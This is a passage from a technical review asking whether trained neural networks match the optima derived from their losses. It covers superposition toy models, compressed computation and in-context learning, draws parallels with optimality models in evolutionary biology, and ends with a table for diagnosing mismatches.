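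Jermyn and colleagues counted the monosemantic neurons, meaning those that respond to a single feature. A neuron qualified if its response to its strongest feature was more than 0.999 of the sum of its responses to all the features. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the training steps) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm these networks used.

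They call the losses indistinguishable, but also describe the loss as slightly lower at higher learning rates. Keeping only the lowest-loss run would mean choosing between two kinds of network based on a tiny difference. They weakly believe that the networks sit in separate basins, because the number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss levelled off. If a path of equal loss connected the networks, they would expect that number to keep changing.

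The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active, so the gradient was zero. A little weight decay on the biases slowly raised them until neurons began to respond. The researchers turned off the decay for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss. Networks trained at different learning rates then all became highly monosemantic. With only one learning rate and one way of setting the starting biases, many seeds might have reached similar solutions, and the researchers might have missed the others.

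Whether more and less monosemantic networks have the same loss depends on the task. When the network had to output the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Even so, starting with negative biases was no longer enough to reach them reliably, and training also needed a high learning rate or less weight decay.

### Differences that do not matter

Runs can also end at different but equally good weights that work in the same way. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, study a transformer that has to find which nodes of a directed graph can be reached from a starting node in a given number of steps. The transformer stores the set of nodes reached so far as an equal mixture of their vectors. They also call this superposition, but it is different from storing more features than dimensions.

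Suppose the transformer has reached k nodes and the next step adds m more. Each old node has a weight of 1/√k in the mixture, so each new node needs the same weight, which makes m/√k in total. Gu and Fu show that if the layer treats all nodes alike, it gives the new nodes a total weight, relative to the old mixture, of

(αA + mB) / (A + √k · B)

Here A = 1 + ηa and B = ηb, where a, b and η are the input weight, bias and output weight of the neurons, and α is the strength of the attention layer's output. If A = 0 and B is not zero, B cancels and the result is m/√k, the ideal value, for every k and m. The four numbers therefore have to satisfy only one equation at the optimum, ηa = −1. One run ended with a = 0.785 and η = −1.274, whose product is −1.00.

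Gu and Fu report that no two trained runs ended at the same weights, but all of them had A close to zero. The values of A show that the runs found the same solution, which a comparison of individual weights would miss. Convergence can be slow. Gu and Fu mention a plateau of 2,000 passes through the data with A at about 0.6, and a run that stopped there would look like a failure of the theory.

### What a report should contain

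Four pieces of information would let a reader judge both the optimum and the typical network:

1. The number of runs, and what varied between them. Changing only the starting weights tests less than changing the training set or the learning rate as well.
2. The share of runs that reached each solution, with solutions grouped by a quantity such as A that ignores harmless differences. If a solution never appeared in N runs, its true share could still be as high as about 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs.
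3. The gap in loss between the solutions, next to the error in measuring the loss. With a gap smaller than that error, the lowest-loss run is an arbitrary choice.
4. The rule for choosing which runs to show, including any that the researchers discarded.

For the networks with five neurons, Elhage and colleagues could have added a line under each picture giving how many of the 1,000 runs had the weights shown and how much higher the loss was in the most common alternative. They had already trained the networks, so they would only have needed to count the runs that reached each solution.

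## Which objective and which constraints define the optimum?

We need to define "best" before we can count the runs that reach the best solution. The optimum depends on the data, the error measure, the penalty and the set of allowed weights. For example, adding a bias moved the border between an antipodal pair and a dropped feature, and widening the hidden layer took Guo and colleagues' networks from representing some features to all of them. An L2,3 penalty can favour more frequencies in modular addition than ordinary weight decay, and free energy favoured the pentagon when data were scarce. In other experiments, researchers have changed one of these choices on purpose, or found that they had changed one by accident.

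### The same data under different penalties

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, shows how large an effect the penalty alone can have. They trained the toy model of superposition with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. On average, one feature was active at a time. The probability that the feature of rank i was active was proportional to 1/i^α, so a few features were common and most were rare.

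They then varied the weight decay γ from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink every feature's vector Wᵢ at each step, as usual. For negative values, they used a different update:

Wᵢ → Wᵢ + η|γ| Wᵢ (1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)

Here η is the learning rate. The update lengthens vectors shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones, so it acts as a penalty that is smallest when every vector has length 1. After training, the lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. The networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions when decay was strong and positive, and nearly all 1,000 features when it was small or negative.

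In the linear autoencoder, weight decay removed the features with the smallest variance. Here it removes the rarest ones first. Suppose weight decay has strength λ, and a feature is active with probability p and has a hidden direction to itself. In this setup, its squared value averages 4/3 when it is active. If its vector has squared length u, the feature adds

(4/3)p(1 − u)² + λu

to the penalised loss. The best u is 1 − 3λ/(8p), or zero if p is below 3λ/8. A rare feature causes little error when the network drops it, but its vector would cost as much as a common feature's. With α = 1 and λ = 0.01, only the 35 most common features are worth storing, however wide the hidden layer is. Liu and colleagues' optimiser applies the decay as a separate step after rescaling the gradient, so their γ is not the λ in this formula, but the same trade-off is at work.

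The penalty also changes how the loss depends on the width m. When the model represents few features, most of the loss comes from the ones it leaves out, and the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When it represents nearly all of them, most of the loss comes from interference, and Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls as about 1/m for α up to 1.5. At α = 1.5, doubling the width removes about 29% of the loss in the first case and half in the second. In four families of language models, they found that the loss falls as about 1/m^0.91. They concluded that these models represent nearly all their features, but did not study why this happens without negative decay.

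At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower reconstruction error. Reconstruction error alone is the wrong standard for the networks with strong weight decay, because their training also penalized large weights. Comparing them only with the best possible reconstruction would wrongly suggest that training had failed.

### With few examples, memorising is optimal

Liu and colleagues drew new examples at every step, so their networks minimised the average loss over all possible inputs. Henighan and colleagues used the same architecture and data source but fixed a training set of T examples, which changes the quantity being minimised. About ten of the 10,000 features were active in each of their examples, which they rescaled to length 1.

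Two such examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so the examples in a small training set are almost all perpendicular to one another. A network with two hidden dimensions can memorise perpendicular examples perfectly:

1. Assign each example to a corner of a regular polygon with T corners and radius R.
2. For each feature that occurs in an example, point its vector at that example's corner, with a length of R times the feature's value in the example.
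3. Give the feature a bias of −(R² − 1) times the same value.

When the network receives an example, it outputs that example's features exactly. The features of every other example stay at zero if the polygon's radius R satisfies R² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)), where T is the number of examples. The corners move closer together as T grows, so the radius has to be at least 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for 30 and about 225 for 1,000. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, a polygon can memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length.

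In networks trained on few examples, the hidden vectors of the training examples formed polygons, while the feature vectors looked like a messy scatter. Memorising a small training set brings the training loss to zero, whereas the pentagon of features that appeared with large training sets captures only about 0.05% of the typical input. The pentagon derived for unlimited data is therefore the wrong prediction for a network trained on 30 examples, and one that appears with five examples represents those examples rather than features.

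Henighan and colleagues had two possible explanations for the training set size at which networks switch from memorising examples to learning features. Memorising more examples needs larger weights, so weight decay might eventually penalise it too heavily. Alternatively, the network might need to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell features apart. Adam Jermyn tested both in a comment published with the paper. The switch point depended on how often features were active but did not change with weight decay. Networks learned features once each one had appeared about ten times in the training set. With features active 0.1% of the time, that takes about 10,000 examples, which lies between the 5,000 that Henighan and colleagues observed and the 20,000 in Jermyn's replication. This rule fitted less well with more hidden dimensions.

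Jermyn also repeated single examples within large training sets. In a set of 30,000, one example that appeared five times replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. He argues that storing a feature helps on every example that contains it, while storing an example helps with all its features each time it appears. The two benefits are equal when the example appears about T/n times, where n is the number of features. In the larger training sets, the observed threshold was close to 0.4 T/n.

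### An objective with an accidental term

Besides storing features in superposition, a network might compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that this is possible in principle in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, where they constructed networks that rearrange m on/off features with on the order of √m · log m neurons. Whether training finds such solutions depends on the objective.

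In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A skip connection supplied x, so the neurons had to compute only ReLU(x). The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² over this range is 1/6, so ignoring half the inputs gives an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active input. The trained network beat this baseline, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they used the more cautious name "compressed computation".

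Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the skip connection. The network first turned each input into a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so the skip connection delivered each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The labels contained no such mixing. The neurons therefore had to learn

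ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M corrects for the overlaps. Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target, which let them change M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With random matrices of increasing size, its loss fell steadily up to a point. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its loss went straight back to the baseline.

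The extra term in the target makes the task easier. Each entry of M is only about 0.03, but for 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, M's eigenvalues run from about −0.7 to 0.5. Since ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, the target has a linear part, and M cancels much of it along the directions with negative eigenvalues. Ignoring those directions then adds less error than ignoring 50 of the original functions. This is probably why the trained neurons concentrated on the 50 or so directions with the largest eigenvalues.

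### Why squared error does not reward sharing neurons

Removing the accidental term was not enough to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim deleted the skip connection and trained the network to output ReLU(x) alone. With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, it computed all of them about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution.

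The floor on interference between feature directions explains why the exponent 2 is special. Take inputs with one active feature of value 1. With 50 neurons and no biases, the 100 possible outputs span at most 50 dimensions. If a network outputs every active feature at strength s, the squared interference in the other 99 outputs adds up to at least s² on average. When this interference is spread evenly, the two errors are

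squared error: (1 − s)² + s²

fourth-power error: (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 functions exact, 50 ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All 100 at half strength | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| All 100 at strength 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

Under squared error, a network that shares its neurons can at best match the loss of one that ignores half the inputs. Inputs with several active features probably break the tie against sharing, because a positive and a negative input can cancel in neurons they share. Under any higher power, many small errors give a lower loss than a few large ones, so sharing is better. The formula for the fourth power is lowest at s = 0.82, and the trained networks' outputs had an average strength of about 0.81. Their advantage over the baseline was about 28-fold, smaller than in the table, presumably because real inputs often have several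 active features and the interference isn't perfectly even.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out the mechanism, in which each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, or codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they placed one feature's activations on another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. A network built from the trained codewords and only three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained loss, and the best code they designed by hand came within 12%. No one has derived the lowest possible fourth-power loss, so the trained networks may not be optimal, although no hand-built network has beaten them.

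*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes from this dispute that researchers need to check the mechanism when a loss falls below a baseline. The baseline also has to be for the same objective that training used.

### A transformer that misses its training optimum

In the cases so far, researchers could write down every term in the objective. With in-context learning, a network picks up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This case is harder because the extra term that seems to explain the networks is not in the training code.

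Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y is w · x plus noise, and has to predict each y from the pairs before it. During training, every sequence used one of M fixed tasks. The best predictor for this training distribution has a known formula. It averages the M stored tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

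exp(−(sum of squared errors on the pairs so far)/(2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor memorises the tasks. A different method, ridge regression, is best if w can be any list drawn from a bell curve, and it also works on tasks outside the training set.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, and their training loss was higher than the memorising predictor's. Training on more sequences per task moved the transformers towards the memorising predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (about 16,000 to 33,000), and towards ridge regression when it was above.

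Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were undertrained by training smaller transformers, whose threshold was lower, for four times as long. The threshold did not move. Even a version of the memorising predictor with optimally blurred tasks did worse on new tasks than the transformers, so blurred memory did not explain the results either. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while making the small transformers larger raised it. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain what the transformers learn.

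### Adding a cost for complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that the transformers are optimal after all if we also charge for complexity. They treat a transformer's output as a mixture of the memorising and the generalising predictor, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising, where

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

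N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' outputs.

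Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the formula favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the lower loss of memorising counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity. The switch happens at η = 0, or

N* = [log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch take four times as long. With many tasks, the two predictors also give nearly the same answers, so ΔL is tiny and the switch may not happen in any realistic training run.

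Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the three constants to some combinations of training time and task number, then predicted the rest. Across 72 tests with different network and task sizes, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with 92% of the classification outputs. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also predicted that the time to the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The measured times followed this trend, but the last two were later than predicted.

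Raventós and colleagues saw transformers above the threshold move only towards ridge regression during long training. But in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, as their formula implies. The urn and regression tasks differ, so this drift doesn't show that the regression networks would eventually memorise too.

### When an added constraint is a discovery

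Every network is optimal under some objective. If we add a large penalty on the distance from any trained weights, those weights become optimal. So when a prediction fails, finding another objective that fits the network is not by itself evidence that training reached an optimum. Any term added to the objective needs support from something other than the failed prediction it was added to explain.

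The best support for a proposed term is finding it in the training setup. Plaut's experiments showed a structure that his loss function could not produce, and Kunin and colleagues found weight decay in his code. Bhagat and colleagues derived M from the architecture, and the advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. Both terms were in the setup before anyone used them to explain the results. Setting M to zero also tested the explanation, which would have been refuted if the advantage had remained.

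Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth-power loss because they expected it to favour spreading errors over all features. They do not claim that it describes squared-error training. Their result concerns a different objective, so it is not evidence for or against a prediction for squared error.

The complexity cost is harder to classify because nothing in the training code computes a predictor's compressed size. In its favour, the formula uses three constants to account for many measurements, including ones outside the fit, and Wurgaft and colleagues report that the formula fails without its assumptions. Raventós and colleagues had also found that larger capacity made their small transformers memorise more tasks, as a lower complexity cost would predict.

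Other details can be adjusted after the fact. The fitted β changes with network size, so the complexity penalty on a given predictor isn't fixed in advance. To test the switching time, Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training because this brought the transformers closer to the predicted course. They also compared only two predictors, and they call the link between a predictor's compressed size and its difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation.

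Writing down a prediction before the experiment would limit this freedom. Borobia and colleagues did this in their comparison of squared and fourth-power losses. They measured how many features can be active at once while some linear rule with a threshold is still guaranteed to recover them all. From fourth-power networks of three widths, they extrapolated a value of 10.79 for a width of 400 and recorded it in the run's configuration before training. The measured value was 10.51. The complexity penalty could be tested the same way. In Wurgaft and colleagues' fits, β falls exponentially as the transformer's neuron layers get wider, so one could extrapolate β from narrow networks to a wider one and predict when the wider one will start to memorise.

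## What does optimality modelling in biology allow one to conclude?

Evolutionary biologists calculate which body or behaviour would leave an animal with the most descendants, then compare real animals with that optimum. Natural selection, the spread of inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce, should push animals towards it. Biologists disagree about what a close match proves and what to do about a poor one. They were arguing about constraints added after a failed prediction long before anyone trained a toy network.

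### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model in biology starts with a strategy set, which is the list of options open to the animal. The currency is the quantity to be maximised, such as food gathered per hour, and it stands in for reproductive success. The constraints are the facts that determine how much of the currency each option yields. The model predicts that the animal will take the option that yields the most. For a neural network, the strategy set is the possible weights, the currency is replaced by the loss, which is minimised, and the constraints come from the architecture and data.

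*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews a classic case, the mating of yellow dung flies. Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay eggs, and males wait there to mate with them. An arriving female almost always carries sperm from earlier matings, which a new male's sperm gradually displaces. The longer the new male copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female.

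The strategy set is therefore the range of possible copulation times, and the currency is the number of eggs fertilised per minute of reproductive activity. The constraints are the speed of displacement and the time a male needs to find a female and guard her while she lays.

If a male copulates for t minutes, he fertilises a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs, where c measures how fast he transfers sperm. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, give the product ct as about 2.2, which means that the last male to mate fertilises about 89% of the eggs. The average copulation lasts about 36 minutes, so c is roughly 0.061 per minute. If searching and guarding take s minutes per female, the male's average rate of gain is

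(1 − e^(−ct)) / (s + t)

The best time to stop is when the gain from one more minute has fallen to this average rate. Biologists call this rule the marginal value theorem. A model of this kind predicted 42 minutes. With the curve above, that corresponds to about 155 minutes of searching and guarding per female, which gives the following rates.

| Copulation (minutes) | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches fertilised per hour |
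|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 0.166 |
| 20 | 71% | 0.242 |
| 30 | 84% | 0.272 |
| 36 (observed) | 89% | 0.279 |
| 42 (predicted) | 92% | 0.281 |
| 60 | 97% | 0.272 |

The prediction is too long by six minutes, about a sixth of the observed time. But a male that stops at 36 minutes loses only 0.7% of the best possible rate, because the curve is almost flat near its top. How good the match is therefore depends on whether we compare the behaviour or the currency. Similarly, a network can satisfy the loss claim but fail the structure claim.

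### What researchers did about the six minutes

One possible reason for the gap was that a male's best copulation time depends on what other males do. In such cases, biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no alternative can displace once almost the whole population uses it. A model that included this dependence gave a similar prediction, so it didn't close the gap.

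Changing one parameter would have closed the gap between prediction and observation. The same formula gives an optimum of 36 minutes if searching and guarding take 95 minutes instead of 155, or if the rate of sperm transfer is a quarter higher. Either change would need support from measurements of the flies, since otherwise the only reason to choose it would be that it gives the right answer.

Later researchers mostly asked the harder question of how copulation time should vary from one mating to another. Small males copulate for longer than large ones. They transfer sperm more slowly, and they need more time to find and guard a female because they lose more fights. Both facts favour longer copulations. A model in which incoming sperm directly pushes out an equal amount of stored sperm predicted the right times for most males, but much longer times than observed for very small ones.

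Microscopy and isotope labelling then indicated that displacement is indirect. A male's sperm first enters a chamber called the bursa, and movements of the female's ducts carry it to her sperm stores. A simulation with this mechanism and measured parameters predicted copulation times close to those observed for males of all natural sizes. The evidence for this new constraint was independent of the copulation times it helped to explain. Copulation time also increases with the size of egg-laden females, and the indirect model matched the slope and intercept of that increase.

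Changing a model's currency can reverse its prediction. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males optimise over a whole day and have limited sperm reserves. It predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, but Simmons and colleagues report the opposite pattern. The two models differ in more than the currency, so we can't tell from the failed prediction which of the model's assumptions is wrong.

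### The case against optimality explanations

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, argued that many biologists had too much faith in natural selection as an optimising force. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on rounded arches produces such spaces, but the mosaics at St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architects designed them to hold mosaics. Similarly, a trait can be useful today even though it arose as a by-product of something else.

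Gould and Lewontin criticise biologists' method of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. They add that when a trait isn't the best possible one, biologists explain this by a trade-off with some other demand, which makes non-optimality a result of adaptation too. A clever enough biologist can find a currency and a set of constraints that make any behaviour optimal, and may never test explanations based on chance, development or ancestry.

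The dung flies show how much freedom a modeller can have. Some matings happen away from dung. If males meet virgin females equally often in both places, the model predicts that these matings will be shorter, because the female will probably mate again before she lays her eggs. If small males search away from dung as an alternative tactic, these matings should probably be longer, because such males may need more time to find a mate. In an experiment, copulations without dung were 10% longer. Shorter copulations would have fitted the first version of the model, so the finding supports the second only if independent observations show that the males follow separate tactics.

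Another example shows the danger of not testing rival explanations. Researchers in the 1990s proposed that females favoured the sperm of larger males, because larger males fertilised more eggs even when every copulation lasted exactly 20 minutes. But large males transfer sperm faster. If c is 0.08 for a large male and 0.05 for a small one, they fertilise 80% and 63% of the eggs after 20 minutes. Both would reach 89% if they copulated for their usual times, about 28 and 44 minutes. Giving all males the same copulation time had produced the difference, so there was no need to assume that females were choosing.

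Theory also gives reason to doubt that selection maximises anything. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, warned that natural selection does not lead inevitably to adaptation. According to Metz (2008), evolution maximises a population's growth rate or the lifetime number of offspring when the environment can change how well each trait does but not which trait does better. Suppose that trait A leaves 3 offspring when food is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce, while trait B leaves 2 and 0.9. Trait A spreads first, but the growing population uses up the food and selection then favours B, so neither trait is optimal in both environments.

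### Does a model test optimality or assume it?

Defenders of optimality models, including the biologist John Maynard Smith, answer that modellers assume optimisation in order to test their assumptions about currency and constraints, not to show that nature optimises. On this view, a failed prediction means that one of those assumptions is wrong, and the search for the mistake teaches us something about the animal. The research on sperm displacement fits this view well, since the earlier model had the mechanism wrong and the flies' behaviour makes sense once it is corrected.

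If we assume optimisation to discover constraints, a good fit can't also be evidence that the animal is optimal. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, accept the value of the models but insist that claims that a trait is optimal need support. They quote the view that optimality models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal" and reject it, because models can fail for reasons other than the modeller's ignorance.

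They separate three claims about a trait:

- The ubiquity claim is that natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- The importance claim is that selection was an important cause.
- The optimality claim is that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives available in that population. This is unrelated to a local minimum of a loss.

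Because of genetics, selection can be important without producing the optimal trait in every animal. Suppose that animals with two different versions of a gene do best, as people with one sickle-cell gene do where malaria is common. Selection strongly affects how common each version is, but some of these animals' offspring inherit two copies of the same version, so the whole population can never have the best trait.

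Because of chance, the ubiquity claim can hold for a trait when the importance claim doesn't. A small advantage s has little effect if 2Ns is far below 1, where N is the effective population size, because random fluctuations then outweigh it. By this standard, the 0.7% difference between a 36-minute and a 42-minute copulation would matter in a population of several hundred flies, if the difference were inherited and translated directly into reproductive success. So the flatness of the curve alone doesn't explain why the flies stop early.

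### When a good fit supports optimality

Orzack and Sober test the optimality claim with a censored model, in which selection is the only evolutionary force. Selection is a sufficient explanation if adding mutation, migration, chance or genetic constraints would not significantly improve the predictions. The model should still include some constraints on which options are available. For example, elephants' inability to fly doesn't show that their way of avoiding predators is poor, since flight was never an available option.

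They require two kinds of evidence:

1. The model's numbers must agree with the data by a statistical standard, so a trend in the right direction is not enough.
2. Individuals must fit the prediction equally well. This requires repeated measurements of each individual, or of families descended from one female.

If a model's prediction matches only the population's average, the data support at most the importance claim. By this standard, the original comparison of a 42-minute prediction with a 36-minute average could not have shown that the flies were optimal, even if the two numbers had been equal.

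The second requirement matters because a population can be in the predicted state without any member following the predicted strategy. Suppose the optimal strategy in a model is to choose option A 60% of the time. A population would match this on average if every animal chose A 60% of the time, but also if 60% of the animals always chose A and the rest never did. Each animal behaves optimally only in the first case, and something other than selection must explain why individuals differ in the second.

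A New Hampshire population of digger wasps passes the test. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another wasp has dug, and she makes about a dozen such decisions in her six-week life. The predicted mix of digging and entering agreed closely with the observed one (test statistic 0.608, one degree of freedom), and chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 44% of the time. The mix also did not differ significantly between females. Orzack and Sober conclude that nesting behaviour in this population is probably optimal, although the same model failed for a population in Michigan.

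A dozen decisions per wasp provide little evidence of uniformity. If one female dug 50% of the time and another 70%, we would expect them to dig 6 and 8.4 nests out of 12, and chance variation in the difference would be about as large as the difference. Orzack and Sober acknowledge in general terms that measuring too few individuals, or measuring each too few times, makes a population look more uniform and so biases the test towards optimality.

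Sex ratios in the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* support the importance claim but not the optimality claim. Researchers measured the proportion of sons that females of 12 strains produced under different conditions and compared it with the optimum. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but for sex ratios in the presence of other females, no strain's rank correlation with the prediction was statistically compatible with 0.95. The strains also differed in how well they fitted the prediction.

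Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of other tests of optimality models and found none that combined both kinds of evidence. Without agreed standards, experts read the same data differently. Two biologists found that a set of sex-ratio data met the predictions with "incredible precision", while a third saw a great deal of scatter.

An exact fit can also fail to rule out a rival explanation. Orzack and Sober cite a case in which a model with selection and a model without it predict the same distribution of variants, so no fit to that distribution could distinguish them. In humans, the numbers of males and females are about equal at the age when reproduction begins, as an optimality model predicts. A simple rival explanation is that sperm cells carry X and Y chromosomes in equal numbers, but this would predict equal numbers at birth, and significantly more boys are born than girls. In this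 case, the sex ratio at birth gives a reason to prefer the optimality model.

Orzack and Sober propose testing adaptationism, the thesis that most traits are optimal, by collecting 40 or 50 well-designed studies and counting the successes. They would accept the thesis if 45 of 50 traits passed. But if researchers revise a failed model until it fits and leave a successful one alone, successes will accumulate whether or not the traits are optimal. Orzack and Sober ask for independent support for any new constraint, which reduces this bias but doesn't make researchers search equally hard for models without selection.

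### Using the models where nothing is optimal

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes empirical, explanatory and methodological adaptationism. Empirical adaptationists hold that selection is so powerful that biologists can predict most traits from it alone, which is the thesis Orzack and Sober want to test. Explanatory adaptationists hold that the apparent design of organisms is the central question in biology and that selection is the answer, even if most traits have other causes. Methodological adaptationists recommend studying organisms by looking for good design. A biologist can accept that recommendation and still expect many of the searches to fail.

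The philosopher Angela Potochnik separates strong and weak uses of optimality models. In the strong use, the biologist claims that selection was the only important influence on a trait. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model represents selection's contribution correctly, so genetics or chance may have kept the trait away from the optimum. Orzack and Sober also see value in models that do not fit, because such models describe what animals should do. Foraging models clarified how selection works when food varies from place to place, whether or not any animal forages optimally.

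### What carries over to networks

A derivation that predicts a network from its loss alone is a censored model because it leaves out the starting weights, the algorithm and the length of training. We can therefore ask, as Orzack and Sober do, whether adding these factors would improve the prediction.

For modular addition, the optimum alone predicts that each neuron uses one frequency but not which one. Wang and colleagues needed the starting weights to predict the frequency. The objective may therefore be a sufficient explanation of one feature of a neuron's weights but only part of the explanation of another.

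Researchers who train networks have two advantages over biologists. They know the loss exactly because they chose it, whereas biologists studying dung flies have to decide whether to assume that the flies maximize eggs per minute or eggs per day. They can also repeat training from new starting weights, whereas yellow dung flies evolved only once. The toy tasks also meet Metz's condition, because with a fixed dataset and a fixed loss, changes in the network never alter which of two sets of weights is better.

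The second advantage lets researchers test seeds in the way Orzack and Sober test individuals. The averages in Elhage and colleagues' phase diagrams and Swaroop's pooled frequency counts describe a population of networks. A group of networks could together cover every frequency even if each one missed several, just as a population of wasps can have the right mix of behaviours without any single wasp having it. To show that training finds the optimum, researchers need to compare each network with the prediction separately.

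Predictions from the optimum also need to be compared with rival explanations that don't use it. A wide network whose neurons had random frequencies would usually cover every frequency too, so full coverage is as uninformative as a distribution of variants that models with and without selection both predict. The margin that Morwani and colleagues measured is better evidence, because a network with random frequencies would not be expected to reach the calculated maximum exactly.

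Knowing the loss isn't enough to tell which quantity training effectively favours. Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent can increase the normalised margin even when the loss contains no penalty on the weights, and the choice of algorithm can favour one solution over another with the same loss. This hidden preference resembles an unknown currency in a biological optimality model. Researchers can investigate it by changing the algorithm while keeping the loss fixed, but biologists have no close equivalent of this experiment for the history of a species.

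Knowing the objective also doesn't tell us which solutions training can reach. In a population, selection compares variants that exist at the same time, and a better one can spread as soon as it appears. Gradient descent usually updates a single set of weights using the slope at that point, so a better solution elsewhere has no influence on it. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, pentagon solutions persisted although hexagons had a lower loss. The shape of the loss landscape constrained training, much as inheritance prevents a population from consisting entirely of animals with two different versions of a gene.

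Biologists also need to consider a trait's history, since a trait that is optimal now may have evolved in a different environment or in an ancestral species. They have to reconstruct that history from related species and fossils. By contrast, a researcher can save a network's weights throughout training to see when a structure appeared, and restart from any saved point with a different seed or algorithm to find out which later outcomes were still possible.

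## What does a mismatch between the optimum and the network show?

A mismatch between predicted and trained weights has six possible causes. Researchers can tell them apart by rescoring, restarting and retraining the network, which they can do as often as they like.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The derivation missed a better solution | Compute the loss of both solutions with the formula used on paper | The trained network has the lower loss |
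| Training minimises a different objective | Compute both losses again with the training code, penalties included | The predicted solution is better on paper but worse in the code |
| Training is stuck | Start training at the predicted solution, and rerun with other seeds | The predicted solution has a lower loss and training stays there, or some runs reach it |
| Training stopped too early | Train longer | The loss keeps falling and the weights move towards the prediction |
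| Several solutions are equally good | Compare runs from many seeds | The weights differ but the losses are equal within measurement error |
| The loss matches but the mechanism differs | Change the network in a way that matters under only one of the mechanisms | The output changes as the other mechanism implies |

### Scoring both solutions under both losses

The first two tests need no new training. They can reveal a missing candidate, as in the task where 50 neurons have to compute 100 functions. When inputs were often active, networks trained on clean labels had a lower loss than the baseline that ignores half the functions. Bhagat and colleagues suspected that the networks were adding a constant to the ignored outputs, which the baseline doesn't do. They built weights by hand that add such a constant, and these matched or beat the trained networks, so the baseline had not been the best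 solution of its kind.

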